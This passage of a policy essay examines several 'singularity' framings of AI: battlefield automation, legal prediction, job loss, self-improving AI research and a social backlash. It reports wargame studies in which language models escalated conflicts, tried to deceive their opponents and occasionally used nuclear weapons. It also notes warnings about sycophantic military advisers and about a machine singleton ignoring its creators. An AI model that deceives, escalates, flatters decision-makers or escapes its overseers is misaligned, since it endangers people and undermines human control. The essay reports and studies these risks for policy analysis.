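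AI shortens some steps more than others. It can process images and radar data very quickly, so human judgement becomes the slowest step. For example, two armies might each find 100 of the other's missile launchers at the same moment. In one army, an officer reviews each target for 10 seconds, so the list takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. In the other, a machine decides in 0.1 seconds per target and finishes in 10 seconds, by which time the officer has approved one target.

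How much this matters depends on how long the missiles take to arrive. The table shows how many targets the slower army has approved by the time the first enemy missiles land.

| Missile flight time | One officer reviewing | Ten officers reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | 30 |
| 2 minutes | 12 | 100 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 100 |

With a flight time of 20 minutes, the slower army can fire at every target before it loses a launcher, so the machine gives its owner almost no advantage. At 2 minutes, the slower army can compensate by adding officers. An army that relies on human review loses the battle only at very short ranges. Automation has likewise gone furthest where time is shortest. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated defences against missiles, rockets and aircraft since at least the 1980s, because these threats arrive too quickly for people to respond.

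An officer who only supervises the fast machine can do little to correct it. She needs 10 seconds to judge a target, so she can check only one of the hundred before the machine finishes. If the machine is wrong about five of them, she has a one in twenty chance of catching an error, and she would catch it only as the last missile launched.

Speed can also hurt the faster army, which wins only if its decisions are almost as good as its opponent's. If 60 of the 100 launchers are decoys, the machine may waste 60 missiles in 10 seconds, while a suspicious officer could stop after the first few. Scharre expects AI to make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable, since machines will make it harder to hide.

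### The pressure to remove human checks

In the example, an army gains if it alone removes the human review and loses if only its enemy does. If both remove it, neither is faster than the other and both make more mistakes, so they would be better off if both kept it. But each would have to trust the other, because software can switch from advising an officer to acting without one, and outsiders can't see the difference. This makes limits on autonomous weapons hard to negotiate.

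Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked Scharre how the United States would respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, warns that fear of Chinese progress makes speed seem necessary for survival, so armies may field systems before they understand the systems' limits.

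The number of weapons matters as well as the speed of each decision. A commander can direct only a few units, usually three to five, which is why armies have so many ranks. If every commander directs four subordinates, an order must pass down six levels to reach 4,096 drones, which takes 12 minutes at two minutes per level. One AI system could direct all the drones at once and let them adjust to one another as the battle changed. Scharre thinks that swarms of this kind could eventually replace today's formations, although he expects the change to take decades, if it happens at all. Human commanders facing such a swarm might be unable to respond in time.

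Armies can be slow to give in to such pressure. Scharre notes that a soldier advancing across open ground faced about two shots in Napoleon's time and could face 200 by 1916. The armies of the First World War still took three and a half years to adapt their tactics. Cavalry officers were also unenthusiastic about tanks. Commanders learn what works mainly by fighting, so human checks might survive years of peace and then disappear within months of a major war starting.

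The PLA's command culture could make it more or less willing to delegate to AI. Kania describes an army that centralizes authority, distrusts junior officers and practises "skip-echelon command", in which senior commanders bypass intermediate ranks and direct small units themselves. AI could appeal to such commanders because it would let them avoid relying on subordinates. But commanders who are unwilling to delegate to junior officers may also be unwilling to delegate to a machine. The PLA is also the army of the Communist Party, which would see any challenge to its authority as a threat. In 2017, the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party.

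### Machines that escalate against each other

Trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and have sometimes caused flash crashes, in which prices fall too fast for anyone to step in. Scharre fears a military equivalent, a "flash war". Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can suspend a war this way because the two sides obey no common authority.

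Whether speed makes automated combat more dangerous depends on how the systems respond to an attack. Suppose that two systems exchange attacks, and each reply is 20 per cent stronger than the attack before it. After 20 replies, the attacks are 38 times as strong as at the start. If people take an hour to approve each reply, this escalation takes 20 hours, during which leaders can telephone each other. At one reply per second, it takes 20 seconds. If each reply is instead 20 per cent weaker, the attacks fade to about 1 per cent of their original strength after 20 replies, and faster systems reach that point sooner.

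People can use judgement that is difficult to write into a rule. Scharre gives the example of an order to use force in self-defence without starting a war, which is ambiguous but which a soldier can interpret. His best-known case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction, where a program with a fixed rule would have reported an attack.

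Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model might do better than a fixed program because it could take into account the stakes and how odd it would be for anyone to fire only five missiles. Researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. The countries could negotiate, trade, arm themselves or attack. All five models they tested escalated conflicts, often in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

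Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. The newer models reasoned skilfully about their opponents and tried to deceive them, but were not peaceful. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. Models under pressure sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw.

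These results are evidence that better reasoning alone would not make a model cautious. They are weaker evidence of what a model would do with real weapons, because nobody dies in a simulation and a model may treat the crisis as a game to win. People are also aggressive in wargames, so the models need to be compared with them. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using an imaginary crisis between the United States and China played by 214 national security experts. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed considerably in particular actions and could be more aggressive.

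The wargames also concern national leaders choosing between threats, talks and attacks. A flash war would more likely begin with simpler systems, such as drones and air defences, that have narrow tasks and no information about the wider crisis. The studies did not test how such systems would react to one another.

### Seeing everything and winning everything

In 2019, Josef Koller of the Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre for space technology, described a "GEOINT singularity". GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence, the study of images and locations. Satellites, AI and worldwide communications would together let anyone, including the general public, see and understand activity on the Earth's surface in real time.

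Better surveillance shortens the delay between images. If a satellite photographs a truck once an hour, and the truck can drive 60 kilometres in that time, it could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres by the next image. With an image every minute, the area is about 3 square kilometres. Halving the delay cuts the search area to a quarter. However frequent, images cannot show what is inside a building or what its occupants intend. Better surveillance can increase the pressure to automate, since officers have more targets to review in less time, but it does not transfer any decision to a machine.

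Making decisions faster than the enemy would not normally provide a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead that lets one actor dominate all others. An army that wins every exchange of fire may still run out of missiles, fail to hold territory, or face an enemy with nuclear weapons. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, compares excessive hopes for AI with the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet's belief in the 1920s that bombers alone could win wars. In Takagi's account, no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of bombing, and the countries being bombed developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. A lasting advantage probably requires a lead that keeps growing, as in an intelligence explosion, so that rivals have no time to adapt.

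In *The Singleton Paradox*, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson argues that most discussion of AI and human decisions is tactical and short-term, and may lead military institutions to overlook a greater disruption. People have so far designed and controlled war. A singleton, or single power at the top of the world, could end that if it were a machine. A state might build the machine to win, but a system able to defeat every rival might also be able to ignore the state.

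### Doubts among Chinese officers

The PLA's own publications contain some enthusiasm for putting machines in command, but also many doubts. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles. At least 20 of these were by people affiliated with the PLA, and most of the others were by arms industry engineers and university researchers.

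Many of the authors did not trust the technology. They wrote that AI could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, that officers would not follow advice they could not understand, and that small changes to an image could deceive a neural network. Losing control of a system could also start or widen a war. The PLA also has little combat data for training AI, its exercises are less intense than real battles, and authors from one naval academy complained that some records existed only on paper. Most of the authors believed the United States was ahead.

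Bresnick chose articles that discussed obstacles, so they show what Chinese experts worry about but not how common those worries are. Censorship may have removed stronger criticism, but engineers who want money for better sensors have a reason to call the current ones poor. Most of the authors wanted China to develop military AI despite the risks, because they thought it offered the best chance of winning a future war. Their distrust makes an early handover of command less likely, but it might not last if China were losing a war.

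Takagi examined a more authoritative source, about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization, and 40 proposed using AI for military decisions, more than for any other purpose he counted. Some authors expected AI to advise commanders at first, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions throughout the battle. They cited a language model's high marks in American law and biology exams as evidence that AI could reach the last phase, but such marks are a poor guide to its ability to command.

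Other articles argued that people would remain the decisive factor and that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it "until the technological singularity arrives". On this view, machine command depends on superhuman intelligence, whereas in Chen's account speed is enough. The newspaper also published warnings, much like Scharre's, that military operations could outpace political leaders and cause unintended escalation.

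More recent statements still favour human command. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that on New Year's Eve 2024 the *PLA Daily* wrote that AI must remain a tool guided by human judgement. South China Morning Post's *China's military warned against dangers of AI sycophancy on battlefield* describes another *PLA Daily* article, about models that give answers users want to hear. A commander who already favours an attack might ask such a model for advice and receive only encouragement. A person would still make the decision, but the model's advice would have weakened the check that human judgement is supposed to provide.

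Such statements are only modest evidence about what China would do in a war, because they are easy to make and a government has good reason to sound responsible. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command, including an eventual "command brain", as the next step after uncrewed weapons, though a distant one. It also concludes that no one can measure from public sources how far the PLA has already integrated AI into its forces.

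### Faster targeting under human command

China paraded uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and ground robots through Beijing in September 2025. In October, Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that could carry out combat-support missions by itself, using a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Reuters also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same task.

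If that claim is accurate, the system was 3,600 times as fast as the planners, though its assessments are only as good as the simulation behind them. A demonstration like this shows that machines can speed up planning without taking command, since a commander who receives the result in 48 seconds can still spend an hour on the decision.

The wars of 2025 and 2026 have been heavily automated, but machines have done little of the commanding. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine's front lines had tens of thousands of drones, but people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not really cooperate. Some drones steer themselves for the last stretch towards a target a pilot has chosen, usually because jamming cuts the radio link, not because the pilot is too slow. Automation can therefore remove people from part of an attack even when the speed of combat does not require it.

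During the American campaign against Iran in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools had reduced work that once took hours or days to seconds. He added that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. This is the military's own account, and it doesn't establish how carefully people check the software's output.

In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that during the war in Gaza, intelligence officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person approved every strike but exercised very little judgement, probably because of the number of names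 and the pressure to strike many targets. Hamas did not have a faster decision cycle, so the enemy's speed cannot explain it.

Some decisions in war also have to be made much faster than others, and so far machines have mainly taken over the ones that allow the least time.

| Decision | Time usually available | Who makes it today |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile | Seconds | A machine, if people have switched on its automatic mode |
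| Strike a vehicle or building | Minutes to days | Usually a person, increasingly with targets suggested by software |
| Plan an operation | Hours to weeks | Commanders and their staff, with some help from AI |
| Widen or end a war | Days to years | Political leaders |

Chen's singularity would require machines to take over most of the decisions in the second and third rows, and Scharre's fear extends to the fourth. Scharre notes that armies have rarely used even the automatic modes in the first row on a large scale, and that the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Faster targeting could still lead to machine command if commanders accept more and more suggestions without checking them. The share of suggestions that officers reject and the time they spend on each would be useful warning signs, but armies do not normally publish these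 figures.

In Ukraine, commanders worry more about how fast methods of fighting change than about the speed of combat itself. Bariiev quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that these methods change every month, and that an army which falls a few weeks behind suffers heavier losses. Engineers and soldiers make these changes by redesigning drones, switching radio frequencies and finding new ways to jam enemy signals. AI could speed up this work by writing software and testing designs, but factories would still have to build the new drones and armies would still have to get them to the front.

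## Which risks and policies each variant brings forward

Each variant of the singularity emphasizes a different harm, which strongly influences which remedies seem reasonable. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes a similar point about comparisons for AI in general. It links the comparison with nuclear technology to outside audits, incident reports and export controls, and the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. In a true singularity, existing laws and institutions could quickly become obsolete, so both sets of policies might be inadequate.

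Makrehchi argues that history contains no true singularity, because people eventually learned to govern every earlier upheaval, from the printing press to nuclear weapons. That is reassuring only if people have enough time to learn to govern the next one. One of his tests is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or break down within months.

Hardly any law mentions a singularity, but some policies depend on the idea. The people who wrote them expect a threshold and would have much less reason for these policies if they didn't. Most policies fit a variant without depending on it. For example, a rule that a human judge must make the final decision addresses a worry about the legal singularity, but people wanted human judges long before anyone had heard of it.

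### Law: cheap answers and the right to dispute them

Aidid and Alarie are mainly concerned with the harm that uncertain and expensive law already does. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. The remedy this suggests is cheap legal prediction for everyone, which companies such as Alarie's have an interest in selling. American rules against practising law without a licence are an obstacle, because a program that tells a tenant how to answer an eviction notice may be giving legal advice. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court began to let approved businesses other than law firms offer legal services, some through software.

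For critics such as Hildebrandt and Markou, the harm is a decision that nobody can contest. They want reasons that people can understand, independent review, and a human with the authority to change the decision. These remedies can make it harder to provide cheap legal answers, since every hearing costs money and takes time.

The European Union's AI Act mostly follows the critics. It classes AI as high-risk if judges use it to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The same applies to AI used in similar ways in arbitration and comparable procedures. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act's preamble says AI may support judges but a person must make the final decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December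 2027, after the European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready.

The Act fits only the legal singularity. It was meant to address bias, errors and opacity, which can harm a defendant however uncertain the law is. But it does not cover the way Alarie expects prediction to spread. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask a commercial program who would win in court, and settle on its answer. The rules for courts do not apply because no judge or arbitrator has used AI, even though the program in effect decided the dispute.

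The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged yearly incomes, would probably have fallen outside it for that reason. Robodebt's victims needed a way to contest their debts rather than protection specifically from machine learning.

Both sides of this debate can overlook what the law requires. A benefits rule that leaves families without enough to eat can still be predictable, come with clear reasons, and be upheld on every appeal.

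### Growth and work: who receives the income

If runaway growth is near, the obvious harm is missing it. The remedies are power stations, data centres and fewer obstacles to building them, which governments and AI companies both promote. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy. The language resembles the growth variant, but a government could want quicker permits for data centres simply because data centres are profitable. The growth variant also draws attention away from who receives the extra output.

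Distribution is the central problem in the employment variant. If wages disappear, people need another income. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. At $1,000 a month for about 270 million American adults, it would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of US GDP.

Sam Altman helped fund a trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. According to results published in 2024, they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The trial is useful evidence about basic income today but much weaker evidence about an economic singularity, because the recipients could still find jobs and other people's wages still supported the tax system.

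Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and capital income the other 40 per cent. A government that taxes wages at 25 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent collects 21 per cent of national income. If the wage share falls to 20 per cent, the same rates bring in only 17 per cent, just as more people need support. The government would have to raise the tax on capital income to 20 per cent to restore its revenue, and to 32.5 per cent to also pay for a basic income worth another tenth of national income. So anyone who expects the employment singularity has a strong reason to favour higher taxes on capital, although owners may respond by moving it abroad.

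Altman proposed a solution to part of this problem in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value, and every adult citizen would receive a portion of both. Land cannot move abroad, and the shares would address Wood's fear of a small class of owners by making citizens part-owners of the machines. This proposal does depend on a singularity idea, because Altman expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero.

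Retraining, by contrast, works only while the threshold is far off. A displaced accountant can retrain as a nurse if machines cannot do nursing. If Chace is right that machines will eventually do any new job more cheaply, retraining only delays unemployment, and the money spent on it might do more good as income support.

Actual laws are much more modest. In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire somebody entirely to AI, after the governor had vetoed a similar bill the previous autumn. The ban protects a warehouse worker whom software would otherwise dismiss for packing too slowly. It does little about the job losses that worry Chace, in which AI replaces workers, because a manager can still decide to replace a customer-service team with a chatbot.

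Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation is a reason. If employers answer honestly, their replies could provide some of the direct evidence about AI use that the payroll studies lack.

Proposals for basic income and capital taxes usually assume that the owners of the machines live in the same country as the people who lose their jobs. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American company's model has no vote on how the United States taxes that company.

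### Science: dangerous knowledge and runaway AI research

One risk of automated research is that an AI system that can do a biologist's work could also help somebody make a more dangerous virus. Biosecurity researchers therefore want AI companies to restrict such help, and companies that make synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. A 2024 US framework instructed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that do these checks, but an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised.

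Such restrictions conflict with the shared data and code that Donoho credits for fast progress. If a biologist publishes everything another laboratory needs to repeat an experiment, people who want to cause harm can use it too. The scientific variant can therefore support either openness or secrecy, depending on whether the concern is the speed of research or the danger of its results.

The other harm is AI research that accelerates until nobody can check it. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 set a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. A model could reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. The threshold depends on a singularity idea, since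 it describes the start of Good's loop in terms a company can measure. However, the second criterion would give a late warning, because several months at five times the normal speed amount to more than a year of ordinary progress.

The speed at which new models appear matters because outside testing takes time. Suppose independent experts need eight weeks to test a model. If a new model appears every 24 weeks, they finish with 16 weeks to spare. If one appears every six weeks, the next model appears before they finish testing the current one.

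The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed in September. Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves, and proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can see how quickly automated research is moving, but slowing it down would take the second and third steps, which no company can carry out alone.

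The same threshold can also justify going faster. If the first country to automate AI research gains a growing lead, a government may want to do it before its rivals. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so as to stay ahead of China. Amodei and Trump disagree more about whether rivals would also hold back, and what an uncontrolled system could do to the winner, than about how powerful AI will become.

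Policies built around these thresholds focus on a few companies' best models. They leave out slower problems, such as journals receiving more machine-written papers than reviewers can read, or researchers dropping questions that machines cannot easily score.

### War: a reason to arm and a reason for a treaty

The battlefield singularity supports opposite policies even more directly. Both policies rest on the claim that an army that keeps people in every decision will lose to one that does not. Husain and Allen conclude that the United States should invest early. A supporter of arms control can conclude that rivals should agree to keep people in command, since neither side gains if both remove them.

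A treaty would remove the fear that drives this race only if each side could detect cheating, which is hard when the change is in software. Another option is to make speed matter less. An army that can absorb a first strike and still fight back, for example with mobile or well-protected launchers, has time to let people decide how to respond.

US policy contains both responses. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons. The directive applies the argument from speed in a limited way by exempting from this review supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy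 defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and a war could make such waivers routine.

The White House fact sheet on a June 2026 memorandum promises accountability and "American AI dominance". It describes a chain of command from the people through the president to the soldier. This chain establishes who is to blame when a machine makes a mistake, but an officer can be accountable for decisions made too quickly for her to follow.

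The government has also resisted limits that suppliers set. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court issued an injunction against the designation.

Campaigners for a treaty include the civil society coalition Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) names unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability among the dangers. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The case for a treaty doesn't depend on combat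 becoming faster than human thought, since a slow machine can also mistake a farmer for a soldier.

Governments discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already covers mines and blinding lasers. A month earlier, 163 states at the UN General Assembly had supported a call to negotiate an agreement on these weapons. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on binding rules.

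A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

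The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty that most want. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty without them would not bind the armies most likely to automate command.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Chen's version of the singularity. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines these weapons as systems that select and attack targets without human intervention in those functions. Software that plans a whole campaign and tells officers which orders to give does not itself select or attack targets. A general who follows its advice because he cannot keep up has lost most of his control, even though every weapon under him may still have a human operator.

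The United States and China have agreed on narrower principles. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle fits the fear of a flash war but also reflects an older fear of false alarms, such as the one Petrov faced. Two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a wider understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

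Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives China's public account, in which Xi called for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent's formula is more specific, but a president could satisfy it by approving the start of an operation and leaving every later decision to machines. Chen also expected people to keep final authority, so even his battlefield singularity might comply with it.

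### The "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

In September 2026, the vocabulary of the singularity entered diplomacy, mainly because Donald Trump dislikes the word "artificial". He had told an AI summit in July 2025, "We should change the name", according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. He suggested "genius" then, but later settled on "super intelligence", or SI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he called the new term "much more accurate", because "artificial" made intelligence sound "fake", and said all US documents would use it.

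Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The Korea Times quotes the American account, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese one as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
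| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Agreement on the name | Both leaders will say SI instead of AI | Not mentioned |

Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* quotes a Chinese spokesperson who politely avoided the disagreement. The spokesperson said that China valued the American position and respected the wording the United States had adopted, but China did not adopt the term itself. The spokesperson added that everyone could seek a consensus as the technology developed.

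Trump's accounts of the substance also varied. Before the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Afterwards, according to Al Bayan, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, not just for minds far beyond human ability. The new name therefore does not commit his government to any view about a threshold, but it could cause confusion. The Institute for Law & AI points out that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts or drafters meant. A channel for "SI incidents" might cover every serious accident with AI or, on a literal reading, none that has happened so far.

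US-China AI safety talks raise practical questions that would need answers even if nobody expected a singularity. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the communication line.

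On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Although its title refers to super intelligence, it applies to AI the kinds of checks that listed companies already have on their accounts.

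### Policies that depend on a threshold

Trump's documents use the vocabulary of superintelligence but do not rely on a threshold. OpenAI's framework does rely on one, although it does not mention a singularity.

| Document | Related variant | Does it depend on a threshold? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for courts | Legal | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| California's ban on AI-only firing | Economic (employment) | No | Yes |
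| Altman's 2021 tax proposal | Economic (employment) | Yes, labour that loses most of its value | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Scientific | Yes, fully automated AI research | Only on itself |
| Amodei's 2026 essay | Scientific | Yes, AI that improves itself | No |
| Pentagon directive of 2023 | Military | Partly, in its exemption for very fast attacks | Within the US military |
| UN mandate of November 2026 | Military | No | The outcome may or may not be |
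| White House Accord | None in particular | No | No |

The binding laws in the table address harms that can happen today, such as an unfair dismissal or a biased recommendation to a judge. Legislators have good reason to prefer such laws, because a court can establish whether a person took part in a decision but would struggle to establish whether an intelligence explosion had begun. But these laws may do little if one of the thresholds is crossed.

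Companies can write more speculative thresholds into their own policies, but they can also change those thresholds under competitive pressure. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised the pledge so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

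## Whether these framings change what people attend to

Some AI policies fit a variant of the singularity, but this does not show that talk of a singularity produced them. Makrehchi believes that whether societies see AI as an ordinary technology or as a singularity determines how they prepare for it. He does not test this claim, and cause and effect could run the other way. For example, a senator who already opposes regulation may start to speak of an AI race because it supports his position.

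Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features, causes and remedies stand out. If a bank replaces 500 call-centre workers with a chatbot, a journalist can present the same facts as an early sign of an economy without jobs, which suggests a basic income, or as ordinary cost-cutting, which suggests stronger unions. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford distinguish the diagnosis in a frame from the proposed response. Arms makers and arms controllers, for example, can agree that the faster army wins but disagree about how to respond.

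Each singularity variant is a frame that also makes claims about the future. Someone who changes her mind after reading that machines will soon do most jobs may be responding to the emphasis on jobs, or she may believe the forecast. Experiments on AI messages rarely separate these two effects.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do, which can help cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. The standard example is a bank run, which the sociologist Robert Merton used in 1948 to explain self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a sound bank has $100 million in deposits, keeps $10 million in cash and has lent out the rest. A false rumour of bankruptcy leads customers to demand $15 million at once. The bank runs out of cash and has to sell loans quickly, at a loss that may bankrupt it. But if the same rumour prompts the central bank to lend it $20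 million, the bank can pay everyone and survive.

Expecting a singularity can help bring about some variants more than others. It can have the most effect in war, where an army that expects its enemy to remove human checks has a reason to remove its own. Employers who expect AI to do junior work may stop hiring juniors before AI can do it. In science, such expectations can attract funding for computers and researchers, but machines will not improve themselves if the methods do not work.

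### A social singularity

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this reasoning to the singularity as a whole. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they expect the technological singularity, whether or not it ever comes. The term applies only if society acts as if the technological singularity were already here or inevitable, and does so forcefully enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. Protests and slower regulation are not enough.

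Jedlička developed the idea as an objection to scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI takes over. He finds that two such scenarios, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that makes the danger worse and hardly anybody who fights back. He expects people to interpret what is happening and then organize. Those who earn their living from the AI industry may defend it as "AI-loyalists", while those who lose work or independence may form a movement against it. The outcome will probably differ between countries, because a strong welfare state can absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere.

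On this account, false beliefs matter as much as true ones. Jedlička notes that whom the public blames for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Even if remote work explains much of the weak hiring of young people, as some studies suggest, anger at AI companies over it could still change the law.

Expecting a singularity could speed up AI development, restrain it or stop it. If fear of the singularity produced a backlash strong enough to prevent it, the forecast would turn out to be false because people had believed it.

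His historical examples support only part of this. The Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s were reacting to machines that employers already used. They are evidence that people resist harm they have experienced, but not that people act on forecasts. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is a better example, because the writers demanded limits on AI before it had replaced many of them.

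Jedlička admits that the timing of a social singularity is hard to predict, and he cites research on crowds that helps to explain why. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, another needs one, and so on up to 99, so each person who joins prompts the next until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other now needs two, only one person riots, even though an opinion poll could not tell the two crowds apart.

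The theory is difficult to refute as it stands because almost any history would fit it. Expectation may push AI in either direction, over years or decades, and Jedlička adds that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He acknowledges that he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

The theory becomes testable if its supporters say in advance which belief should change which policy, and by how much. For example, researchers could survey people in 20 countries every year on whether they expect AI to surpass human abilities within a decade, and track AI laws and spending in the same countries. If Jedlička is right, policy should change more where this belief spreads faster, even among countries with similar job losses and AI accidents. It would count against him if policy followed only the job losses and accidents, and more heavily if the technological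 threshold arrived after years in which people widely expected it but investment and regulation did not change.

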